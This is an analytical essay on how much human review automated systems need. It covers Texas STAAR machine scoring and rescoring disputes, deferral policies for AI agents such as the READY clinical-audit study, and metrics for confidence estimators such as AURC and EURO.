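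These figures treat every change as a correction, which overstates the benefit of human readings. On low-confidence answers, a second human would disagree with the first 21% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the engine. If a good score is one that another reader would agree with, each human reading improves the chance of a good score by only about 6 percentage points, and the cost per improvement rises to more than $20. On typical answers, a human reading brings no improvement by this test.

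Andrew Ho, a Harvard testing expert who advises the state, gave the best argument for limiting human review when he told the court that the engine "does better than what you would have gotten" from a second human reader. But agreement between scorers measures consistency, not whether a score is right. Readers' random mistakes tend to cancel out over a whole school, while an engine that undervalues a particular style of writing will do so for every student who writes that way. A school with many such students would get a lower rating, even if the engine's overall agreement rate were high.

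### Why some readings are random

Random readings are an inefficient way to correct scores. In the eight-case example, giving one of the two reviews to the least confident case and the other to a random case among the remaining seven leaves 1.03 expected errors instead of 0.80. In Texas, human readers changed 12.9% of the short-answer scores they checked at random, less than half the rate for low-confidence answers.

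The random sample shows how often the engine is wrong when its confidence is high. If the state read only low-confidence answers, an overconfident engine could make the same mistake on thousands of other answers without anyone noticing. Random sampling also lets the agency check results for groups of students, such as those still learning English, and supplies the answers for retraining the engine.

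It is less clear that this requires 10% of all answers. The sample contained at least 30,000 answers to each question, but 1,000 would be enough to estimate an agreement rate of 87% to within about two percentage points. Retraining used only about a quarter of the sample. The agency could probably correct more scores by shrinking the sample and raising the confidence threshold, since answers just above the current threshold are likely to be harder than average. The study also suggests enlarging the random sample to reach 25%, which would fill the quota but correct fewer scores.

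The purpose of the quota may explain why nobody calculated this. ESC Region 13's guide for schools, *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* (2024), describes the human readings as "quality control". A 25% share may reassure parents, but monitoring the engine takes a different number of readings than correcting its mistakes, and a single quota covers both.

### What the rescoring figures show

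School districts can ask for a human to rescore an answer, and the score can't fall as a result. The fee is $50 if the score stays the same, and nothing if it rises. Dallas submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% came back with higher scores, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Statewide, 28% of about 21,600 tests came back with higher scores.

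These percentages are a poor measure of how often the engine is wrong. Districts choose tests that look likely to gain points, so the engine's error rate on all tests could be much lower. The rules also count only increases, so ordinary disagreement between graders regularly produces them. In the random sample from 2024, the engine and the human gave different scores for ideas on 41% to 51% of essays. The average scores were nearly equal, so the human's score was probably higher in about half of those cases. Even if Dallas had chosen its essays at random, rereading them might have raised the scores of more than 20%.

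The state also points out that the roughly 6,200 score increases in 2025 are a tiny share of more than 3 million reading tests. But nobody rescored most of the other tests, so this doesn't show that their scores were right.

Ordinary disagreement can't easily explain the third-grade results. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% gained points. Nearly 40% gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, about 70% of the third-grade tests submitted for rescoring gained points. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's score for ideas differed from the human score by two points or more on only 7% of third-grade essays. Something may well have gone wrong with the 2025 question or with how the engine graded the answers. The 2025 random sample would be better evidence than the rescoring requests, because nobody chose its essays for their low scores.

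Texas schools' requests to rescore STAAR answers nearly tripled in 2026. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, found that the scoring engine had originally graded most of the answers that gained points. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that schools made 64,489 requests and that more than 13,300 scores, about 21%, rose. The engine had given 58% of the scores that rose, and humans the other 42%.

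Humans grade only about a quarter of all answers, so their scores were overrepresented among the increases. But humans get the hardest answers, and it is unclear how many of the requests concerned their scores, so this doesn't show that they are less reliable than the engine. Still, later readers raised some human scores as well as some of the engine's.

In a 2026 review of more than 1.6 million exams, about 27,200 students gained credit, and nine schools and five districts got better ratings, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The review covered very short answers, such as a number or a word, and the agency says the engine hadn't graded any of them. For example, reviewers might decide to accept "ferst" for "first". The review still shows that small changes in scores can alter a school's rating.

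### The dispute between the state and the districts

Districts have complained since the first round of automated scoring in December 2023, when more students got zeros on written answers. The agency replied that many of those students were retaking the test after a low score, and that the new scoring rules allow a zero for an answer without coherent structure or evidence. Some districts sued in 2024, partly over automated grading, to stop the state from publishing school ratings.

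They lost on appeal in July 2025. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals noted that they had offered no expert testimony against the engine. It also held that rescoring can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right. This is a fair point about a single essay, but it is less convincing as a defense of the system, because the system treats the human score as correct whenever a human reads the answer.

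The districts' better argument is about how the state uses the scores. Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent in Alpine, objected that the rating system makes no allowance for error. About 37% of the 79 tests rescored in her district gained points. A one-point disagreement is normal in essay grading, but it can matter a great deal to a student near the passing mark or a school near the line between two ratings. At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 rescored tests gained points, and seven students went from failing to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English.

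The confidence threshold doesn't account for this difference, since it identifies answers that are hard to score whether or not another point would affect anything else. As in privilege review, a human reading is most useful when it could change the outcome. The agency could send more answers to humans when a student is within a point or two of passing. But it would have to wait for the student's other scores, which would be difficult within 21 days, and parents might object that some children get more attention than others.

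### Who pays for a wrong score

The state pays for the human readings in the quota, but students and schools suffer from the remaining scoring errors. An agency that considers only its own budget will therefore choose too few human readings, even if it estimates the engine's accuracy perfectly.

The rescoring fees suggest that districts value a higher score more than the state does. If Dallas paid $50 for each of its unsuccessful requests in 2025, it spent about $176,000, or $93 for each test that gained points. The quota implies that correcting a short answer is worth at most about $15 to the state. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because a test can gain several points and a district benefits from a higher score even if the original was right. Other districts have paid similar amounts. CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*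 reports that Arlington paid more than $170,000 to have 4,300 tests regraded by hand, about $40 each. Six of its schools rose by a letter grade, and the state's education commissioner acknowledged errors in how some scores had been processed.

Rescoring also mainly benefits districts able and willing to pay for it. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right* (Cave, 2025) criticizes a system in which districts with budget deficits must either accept doubtful scores or risk $50 per test. The principal of the Dallas high school said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to take that risk. Nobody has a reason to request a review of a score that is too high, so the process corrects only scores that are too low.

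If every unsuccessful request in 2026 cost $50, districts paid more than $2.5 million in fees. By the state's estimate of grading costs, that money would have paid for at least 1.5 million more human readings before the scores went out.

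## Business agents, with a reliability target and paid reviewers

Texas fixed the amount of human review and let the number of errors vary. A company that deploys an AI agent may instead want to guarantee a certain share of correct results and pay for as much review as that takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). The company sets a reliability target, and READY looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets it.

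READY was tested on clinical audits, which check past care against a medical standard. One audit determines whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searches the patient's record, applies the standard, and returns a verdict (yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous) along with its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the hospital accepts the verdict. Otherwise the audit goes to a clinician.

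### What a target costs

Reliability is the share of audits that end up right, whoever decides them. Let c be the coverage, s the selective risk, h the reviewers' error rate, r the review cost and k the cost of running the agent on one case. Then

reliability = c(1 − s) + (1 − c)(1 − h),

cost per case = k + r(1 − c).

The agent finishes its work before anyone decides whether to accept it, so k is the same at every threshold. If r is also constant, the cheapest policy is the one with the fewest reviews, and the reviewers' pay has no effect on the threshold. If the price of a review rises from $20 to $200, READY picks the same policy and the bill for reviews rises tenfold. If the company had put a price on errors instead of setting a reliability target, more expensive reviews would have lowered the threshold.

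Pay can still decide which agent to buy. Suppose one agent costs $1 per case and needs review on 39.2% of cases, while another costs $3 and needs it on 29.6%. The second is cheaper overall once a review costs more than about $21. (The prices are invented, since Chatrath and colleagues measure the amount of review and don't put a dollar figure on it.)

They ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits. They used half the audits to choose each threshold, aiming five percentage points above the target, and the other half to test it. A policy qualifies only if the test results support the target with 95% confidence. The researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the deferred audits right, but nobody reviewed those audits.

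| System | Accuracy alone | Reviewed, target 71% | Reviewed, target 76% | Reviewed, target 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 1.9% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

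GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate on their own, but at a target of 76% GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its stated confidence is worse at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro outputs only five different confidence values, so it has few thresholds to choose from. None of those thresholds was good enough at 76%, so it meets the target only because a clinician redoes every audit.

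GLM-5.2 failed the 76% target although its estimated reliability was 76.2%, because with 375 test audits the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%. Aiming 7.5 points above the target would have fixed this, but reviewers would have had to check 32% of the audits. Part of the reviewing is therefore due to uncertainty about the agent, which a longer test would reduce. Most of the policies that passed overshot their targets. Claude Sonnet 5's policy for the 76% target, for example, reached an estimated 86%.

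The three targets are odd choices for a hospital, because a target of 76% allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues report results for these targets because most systems can reach them without sending everything to a clinician. The targets therefore reflect what the agents can do rather than how much harm a wrong audit causes.

The definition of success matters as much as the target. In 22% of the runs, the agent made a disqualifying mistake in its procedure, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. When the researchers counted those runs as failures, the share of audits under review, averaged over all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53% to 70%.

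### The last few errors

A target hides how quickly the cost of avoiding another error rises. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5, per 100 audits:

| Policy | Reviews | Correct audits | Extra reviews per extra correct audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 71% | 0.8 | 75.9 | – |
| Target 76% | 22.4 | 83.9 | 2.7 |
| Target 80% | 37.9 | 87.1 | 4.8 |
| Review everything | 100 | 90.0 | 21 |

If a review costs $40, raising the target from 76% to 80% costs about $190 per extra correct audit, and going from 80% to full review costs about $860 per extra correct audit. A manager who picks a round number for reliability may never look at these figures, but would see them if required to put a price on a wrong audit.

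No policy can exceed 90% accuracy here, because the clinicians are assumed to be 90% accurate. Once the target reaches 85%, every system sends more than nine in ten audits to a human, partly because the method adds a five-point margin to the target, which brings it to the 90% ceiling.

The eight-case example shows the same rise when the target limits errors among the system's own answers. With a limit of 8%, the system can answer the four surest cases, whose selective risk is 7.5%. A fifth answer would raise it to 10%. Any threshold between 0.80 and 0.85 would select the same four cases, so the limit implies an error penalty between 4 and 5.67.

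| Limit on errors among answers | Cases answered | Implied penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2.33 to 4 |
| 8% | 4 | 4 to 5.67 |
| 5% | 3 | 5.67 to 11.5 |
| 4% | 2 | 11.5 to 19 |
| 2% | 1 | 19 to 49 |

Tightening the error limit from 5% to 4% withdraws the answer that has a 0.92 probability of being correct, which gives up 11.5 correct answers for each error avoided. With perfect reviewers at $8 a case, deferring the case with a probability of 0.40 costs about $13 per error avoided, and deferring the one at 0.98 costs $400.

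### When a price, an error limit and a coverage limit agree

An error limit appeals to people who can't put a number on the penalty for a rejection. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, a 2022 paper on classifiers that can reject, describes two ways to do without that number, which are to maximize coverage while keeping accuracy above a floor, or to maximize accuracy while keeping coverage above a floor. Franc, Průša and Voráček (2023), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy has the same form under either limit as under an explicit penalty. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, gives it if that loss is below a threshold, and rejects the case if it is above.

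The eight cases show why. Suppose a policy answers the case at 0.70 and defers the one at 0.85. Swapping them leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the expected errors by 0.15, so the original policy can't be optimal under any of the three rules. Every optimal policy therefore answers cases in order from the surest down, and the rules differ only in how they decide where to stop. A penalty of 5, an error limit of 8% and a minimum coverage of 50% all lead to stopping after four cases.

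The proof needs one refinement for cases exactly on the threshold. Four answers leave a little room under the 8% limit, so the system can also answer the case at 0.80 one time in six. Its expected errors are then 0.333 over 4.17 answers, or exactly 8%. Few businesses would want to choose at random which customers get a human, but this is hardly necessary with thousands of cases at slightly different probabilities.

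The two rules are equivalent only for a given set of cases, and their thresholds can differ when the cases change. Suppose ten easy cases, each with a probability of 0.99, are added to the eight. At a penalty of 5, the system answers the ten new cases and the same four as before. Under the 8% limit, it can now answer 17 of the 18 with a selective risk of 7.6%. These include the case at 0.60 that it used to defer, because the easy cases lower the average risk. The implied penalty falls to between 0.67 and 1.5. A company could therefore meet its target every month while customers with difficult problems got worse answers.

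Under a quota, by contrast, the implied penalty rises when the cases get easier. Only a fixed penalty ensures that a given case is treated the same way regardless of the other cases.

When reviewers are bad, a target on overall reliability may also have effects that surprise the person who set it. The table uses the eight-case example to compare such a target with a price of $100 per error and $8 per review. The target requires the system and the reviewers together to get 89% of the cases right.

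| Reviewer's error rate | Cases deferred under the price | Cases deferred under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 15% | 3 | Target out of reach |

A system that has to meet a reliability target sends more cases to review when its reviewers are less accurate, because each review closes less of the gap to the target. In READY, which has such a target, the average share of audits under review rose from 53% to 76% when Chatrath and colleagues lowered the clinicians' assumed accuracy from 90% to 80%. A system that weighed the price of each review against its benefit would send fewer cases to the less accurate reviewers, because their work is worth less. Sending them more makes sense if the target is a contractual promise, but it is a strange way to reduce harm.

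### Learning to defer

Learning to defer drops the assumption that the reviewer errs equally often on every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training a system to choose which cases to pass to a particular human reviewer, and Mozannar and Sontag later found a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together.

The training data include the human's decision on each case and the right answer. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) defines an expert's cost on a case as a fixed fee plus a weight times the expert's error, which is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if not. If the weight is 1, the fee is the review cost r, and the usual deferral formula applies, except that h is now the chance that this human gets this case wrong.

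With an error cost of 1, a review cost of 0.08 and a human error rate of 4%, the threshold is 0.88 and the system answers three of the eight cases. If the human errs 30% of the time on the case at 0.70, perhaps because it concerns a rare drug, the threshold for that case falls to 0.62. The system should then answer that case and still defer the one at 0.85. No single confidence threshold produces that policy, so the simple form of the proof about prices and limits doesn't cover it.

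An error count jumps from 0 to 1, which gives a training algorithm no direction for improvement, so researchers train on a smoother substitute. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute is "consistent", meaning that minimizing it leads to the best deferral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

Standard methods for learning when to defer need every expert's decision on every training case, which is expensive if the experts are doctors. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert per case, and mostly when the answer would settle a disagreement between the deferral rules still under consideration. In their experiments on classification datasets, they matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the queries. Their guarantee of savings assumes that at least one expert is right on every case, which a clinic can't count on.

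### How much a review may cost

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, calculated how expensive reviewers can become before deferral is no longer worthwhile. They used conformal prediction to make a classifier produce a set of answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. They enforced this rate separately for common and rare outcomes, because a classifier can meet it over all cases while missing nearly every rare one. The system answers if the set contains exactly one answer, and defers to a human if it contains both possible answers or neither.

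They set the cost of a false alarm at 1 and raised the cost of a missed positive case from 5 to 50. The break-even review cost rose from 0.82 to 4.35, so making a miss ten times as costly justified paying reviewers only about five times as much. At their standard settings, deferral saved money as long as reviewers erred in fewer than 18% of cases.

All 15 datasets are tables of numbers and categories about things like loan defaults, card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. None involves language, so the break-even figures don't apply to a system that reads contracts or clinical notes. The savings also varied a lot between datasets. Deferral cut expected costs by 65% for truck failures and 14% for loan defaults, compared with a classifier that always decides and uses a threshold adjusted for the costs.

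The average saving from deferral is unclear. At a review cost of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.313 per case with deferral and 0.510 without it, a saving of 39%. Elsewhere they give the cost without deferral as 0.340, which would make the saving about 8%. The review cost can't explain the difference between 0.510 and 0.340, because a classifier that never defers has no review costs.

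### Reviewers who know that the system deferred

All these calculations take the human error rate as given, but that rate depends on which cases people receive and what they see. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that an AI system had deferred. With each photograph, the screen showed the AI's prediction, a message that the AI had deferred, both or neither.

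People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither message and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder on photographs they thought were difficult. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy, because people followed it more when it was wrong. On photographs that the AI had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

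A utility function should use the human error rate on deferred cases, which can be much higher than the rate across all cases. In the project's records from before the experiment, individual volunteers were right on about 96% of photographs, so a designer relying on those records would assume an error rate of about 4%. On the deferred photographs, the error rate was around 40%. Part of the gap comes from the setup, since the participants were beginners and the researchers chose photographs so that the AI was wrong on half, but difficult photographs are also the ones a deferral system sends to people.

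With an error cost of 1 and a review cost of 0.08, raising the human error rate from 4% to 38% lowers the threshold from 0.88 to 0.54, and only the case at 0.40 is still worth deferring. The wording on the screen has a smaller effect. Without the notice that the AI had deferred, the threshold would be 0.50. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the two messages to have the same effects on other tasks or on experts, so a business would have to measure them on its own cases.

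People who see an AI's answer also become less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", which is an error penalty of 1. They declined to answer 41% of the time without AI and 8% of the time when they could consult it.

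The share of all questions they answered correctly also fell, from 27% to 16%. At a penalty of 1, that is a loss of about 5 points per 100 questions without AI and about 60 with it. They would have done better by never answering, as would many of the language models that researchers have told about a penalty. The money did have some effect, since without it only 2% of responses were "I don't know" when AI was available. Results were similar when the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

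Film trivia with deliberately bad advice is very different from office work, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the advice is usually right. But the cases an agent defers tend to be ones where its advice is poor. Among the audits that go to a clinician when Claude Opus 5's target rises from 71% to 76%, the agent's own verdict was right only about 53% of the time. A clinician who sees that verdict may accept it when they should ask a specialist or order a test. Using a fixed error rate for the reviewer leaves out those options and assumes the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's.

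The remedy is to measure reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, using the screen they will have in practice. READY can use these measurements in place of the assumed 90%, and it calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy still qualifies. At a target of 76%, that minimum is 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. If clinicians are right 90% of the time, a hundred checked reviews would be enough to reassure a hospital that they meet the minimum for Sonnet. The minimum for Luna is only one percentage point below 90%, and measuring accuracy that precisely would take about 3,500 reviews.

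### When the agent's actions cannot be undone

A clinical audit reviews past cases, so its verdict can safely wait for a clinician. An agent that pays invoices or deletes records can do damage before it reports any confidence. The central complaint in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is that agents often make irreversible mistakes early, so a confidence score at the end comes too late.

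Suppose an agent makes 100 payments, ten of them wrong, and each uncorrected mistake costs $100. Reviewing a payment costs $8 and always finds any mistake. A reviewer can check all 100 payments before they go out, or the agent can finish first and then flag for review the 15 that look doubtful in hindsight, which include nine of the ten mistakes.

| Policy | Cost if a mistake can be undone for $20 | Cost if it can't be undone |
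|---|---|---|
| No review | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Review all 100 before payment | $800 | $800 |
| Review the 15 flagged afterward | $400 | $1,120 |

Waiting until the end to request a review is better when mistakes are reversible, because the agent has learned more by then and wastes less of the reviewer's time. But a late review of an irreversible mistake costs money and saves nothing, so in that case the company should pay for 100 early reviews, even though 90 of them find nothing wrong.

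The deferral formula can also set a separate threshold for each action. With the same $8 review and 2% reviewer error rate, the threshold falls from 97.2% for a $1,000 error to 18% for a draft that would cost $10 to fix.

An agent's success rate on a whole task is hard to infer from its confidence at each step. If an agent is 98% sure of each of 20 steps and its errors are independent, it completes the task correctly 67% of the time. If all its errors fall in the same few runs, it does so 98% of the time. An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so its errors tend to occur together, and a threshold on single steps can't guarantee a success rate for the task. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps so far, and averaging over all stages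 hid overconfidence late in the task.

They argue that the useful quantity at each step is how much the outcome would improve if a human stepped in now. An agent may be very likely to fail when a human can no longer help, or fairly likely to succeed just before an action that a human should check. Estimating this improvement is much harder than choosing a threshold for finished audits. Chatrath and colleagues could test hundreds of policies on the same saved runs, because accepting or deferring a finished verdict doesn't change what the agent did. If a human steps in halfway, everything afterward may change, so a company has to run or simulate the agent again for each policy it considers. READY's framework allows for this, but READY has so far tested only deferral at the end.

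## The EURO metric, which compares systems across all error costs

A hospital that buys an auditing agent can set its own reliability target, but the developer has already chosen the agent's confidence estimator, the method for computing its confidence in an answer. The developer might ask the model for a probability, multiply the probabilities of the words in its answer, or train a separate classifier to predict which answers are wrong. The developer usually has to choose one estimator for all its customers before knowing whether an error will cost them $10 or $10,000. Several metrics are meant to help with this choice by scoring an estimator over many thresholds at once.

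### The risk-coverage curve and its area

The most common of these metrics, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), doesn't include costs. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks a system's answers from most to least confident, then finds the selective risk for the top answer alone, for the top two, and so on until every answer is included. Plotting these values against coverage gives the curve, and AURC is their average, so lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes AURC as the expected error rate when coverage is picked at random, with every level equally likely.

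An error near the top of the ranking raises the selective risk at every later step. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) shows that, with N answers, an error at rank r adds (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/N)/N to the area. With eight answers, an error adds 0.340 in first place, 0.215 in second and 0.016 in last. Moving an error from first place to second reduces the area seven times as much as moving one from seventh to eighth.

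Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that a few confident errors can therefore outweigh everything else. Three invented systems with eight answers each illustrate the problem. The third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one.

| System | Ranks of its errors | Correct above wrong | AURC | AUGRC |
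|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 8 | 50% | 0.355 | 0.141 |
| Y | 4, 5 | 50% | 0.190 | 0.141 |
| Z | 3, 4, 5 | 40% | 0.342 | 0.234 |

X and Y are equally accurate and rank their answers equally well, but X's AURC is almost twice as high. Z makes more errors than X and ranks its answers worse, but has a better AURC. Traub and colleagues found a real case like this among systems that classify small photographs. The most confident errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a few bad labels may have determined which system had the better AURC.

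Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of undetected errors, meaning those among the answered cases, by the number of all cases, including those the system declined, and averages the result over all levels of coverage. Moving an error one place down the confidence ranking therefore always lowers its weight by the same amount. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence estimators on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three estimators on five of the datasets.

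Whether AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is a flaw depends on the customer. A clinic that lets the system answer only the few cases it is surest of cares mostly about errors in those cases, so AURC may suit it better than AUGRC. But a developer who uses AURC out of habit favors such clinics without having decided to.

AURC and AUGRC use only the order of the answers when ranked by confidence, so they miss overconfidence that doesn't change that order. The overconfident system in the eight-case example has the same AURC and AUGRC as a calibrated one, although it answers two cases too many at a penalty of 3. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) consider this a major flaw, though they accept that it matters less to a user who finds the best threshold by testing.

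*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that scores 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A system that never answers scores 0. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same AURC, 0.75 and 0.74, but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama was close to 100% confident in more of its wrong answers than Mistral was. Recalibrating Llama's confidence using other questions raised its score to 0.02, which removed nearly all the harm but left the model barely more useful than one that never answers.

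### How EURO works

EURO, short for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle", accounts for both the ranking and the stated probabilities. It starts with G, the gain from trusting a correct answer, and B, the gain from withholding a wrong one. Subramani and colleagues divide both by G + B, which turns B into the confidence threshold t and G into 1 − t. They call the threshold u and treat it as the task's risk level.

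For each t, the estimator trusts the answers with a confidence above t and withholds the rest. EURO divides the resulting utility by that of an oracle, a perfect estimator that trusts every correct answer and withholds every wrong one:

EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × correct answers trusted + t × wrong answers withheld] / [(1 − t) × all correct answers + t × all wrong answers].

The oracle scores 1 at every threshold, and an estimator that gets every decision wrong scores 0. The area under the curve from t = 0 to t = 1 summarizes the estimator in one number.

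Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and an estimator assigns 0.5 to every answer. When t is below 0.5, the estimator trusts everything, including the 50 correct answers, and withholds no wrong ones:

EURO(t) = 50(1 − t) / [50(1 − t) + 50t] = 1 − t.

When t is 0.5 or above, it withholds everything, including the 50 wrong answers:

EURO(t) = 50t / [50(1 − t) + 50t] = t.

The score falls from 1 to 0.5 and then rises back to 1. Each half contributes 0.375 to the area, for a total of 0.75.

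This estimator's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, is 0, the same as the oracle's. The table also includes an estimator that assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every correct answer and 0.25 to every wrong one.

| Confidence assigned | Calibration error | EURO at t = 0.5 | EURO at t = 0.9 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
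| 0.75 if correct, 0.25 if wrong | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The second estimator has the worst calibration error of the three, although it separates right from wrong answers perfectly. EURO ranks it just behind the oracle. At a threshold of 0.9, it and the estimator that always assigns 0.5 both lose a little because neither gives any answer enough confidence to meet the threshold.

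On a task with 50% accuracy, an estimator that doesn't distinguish between answers at all still gets an area of 0.75, so scores on that task should be compared with 0.75 instead of 0.

### Results on three tasks

Subramani and colleagues tested estimators on six open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions (MMLU), calls to software tools (APIGen) and one-sentence summaries of scientific papers (SciTLDR). Raw confidence is the product of the probabilities the model gave to each token of its output. Histogram recalibration replaces that number with the accuracy of earlier outputs that had similar raw confidence. Their own method, ACUTE, trains a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the output is correct. The table shows the version of ACUTE that uses the later layers. Low risk means a threshold below 1/3, and high risk means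 2/3 or above.

| Task | Risk level | Raw confidence | Histogram recalibration | ACUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Low | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | Medium | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MMLU | High | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Tool calls | Low | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Tool calls | Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Tool calls | High | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Summaries | Low | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Summaries | Medium | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
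| Summaries | High | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On MMLU, the models' raw confidence is too high, so at high thresholds they give answers they should withhold. On tool calls it is too low, partly because multiplying many token probabilities gives a small product even when each one is high, so at low thresholds they withhold calls that would have worked. A developer who tested raw confidence only on low-risk MMLU questions would have seen a score of 0.90 and missed both problems.

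On tool calls, histogram recalibration has a calibration error of only 0.02, compared with 0.07 for ACUTE. But its area over all thresholds is 0.78, the same as assigning the average accuracy to every call, while ACUTE reaches 0.87. Choosing by calibration error would therefore have meant choosing the less useful estimator. ACUTE also adds little delay. One larger model took about 16 seconds to generate a tool call, and a version of the classifier added less than a thousandth of a second. However, ACUTE needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have.

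The scores on high-risk summaries are identical because withholding everything is nearly the best policy when most outputs are wrong and the threshold is high. A summary counted as correct if it overlapped enough with a human-written one, and only about 22% did. By the formula, an estimator that withholds every summary scores about 0.94 at high risk if 22% of the summaries are correct, and 0.92 if 30% are. An estimator can therefore score 0.92 without being able to tell good summaries from bad ones.

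The researchers also varied how much overlap a summary needed to pass. With a looser standard, about 60% of the summaries passed, and histogram recalibration scored 0.60 at high risk for Gemma 3 12B. With a stricter standard, 6% passed and it scored 0.98, although the estimator had hardly improved.

EURO is therefore suitable for comparing estimators on the same answers, as Subramani and colleagues do, but not for choosing between models. A model that got every answer wrong would score a perfect 1 if its estimator withheld them all. To choose between models, the developer needs a score that isn't divided by the oracle's, such as points earned at a stated error penalty.

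### What averaging over costs assumes

The area under the EURO curve averages over all the utility functions, so it depends on how much weight each one gets. It gives equal ranges of the threshold equal weight. Half the weight therefore goes to thresholds below 0.5, where a wrong answer does less harm than a correct one does good. Penalties above 9 get a tenth of the weight, and penalties above 99 get a hundredth. The three legal experts' costs for privileged documents all gave thresholds of at least 0.8, so about four fifths of the range would be irrelevant to them.

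Older metrics also contain hidden weights. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) asked which distribution of costs, if any, would make a metric rank predictions by their average utility. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), weights all thresholds equally. Log loss, which penalizes a wrong answer by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it being wrong, weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). The accuracy of decisions to trust or withhold at a threshold of 0.5 puts all its weight on that threshold, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

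The table shows each metric's weights relative to its weight at 0.5, using EURO's scale of 1 − t for trusting a correct answer and t for withholding a wrong one.

| Metric | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 25 |
| BAS | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

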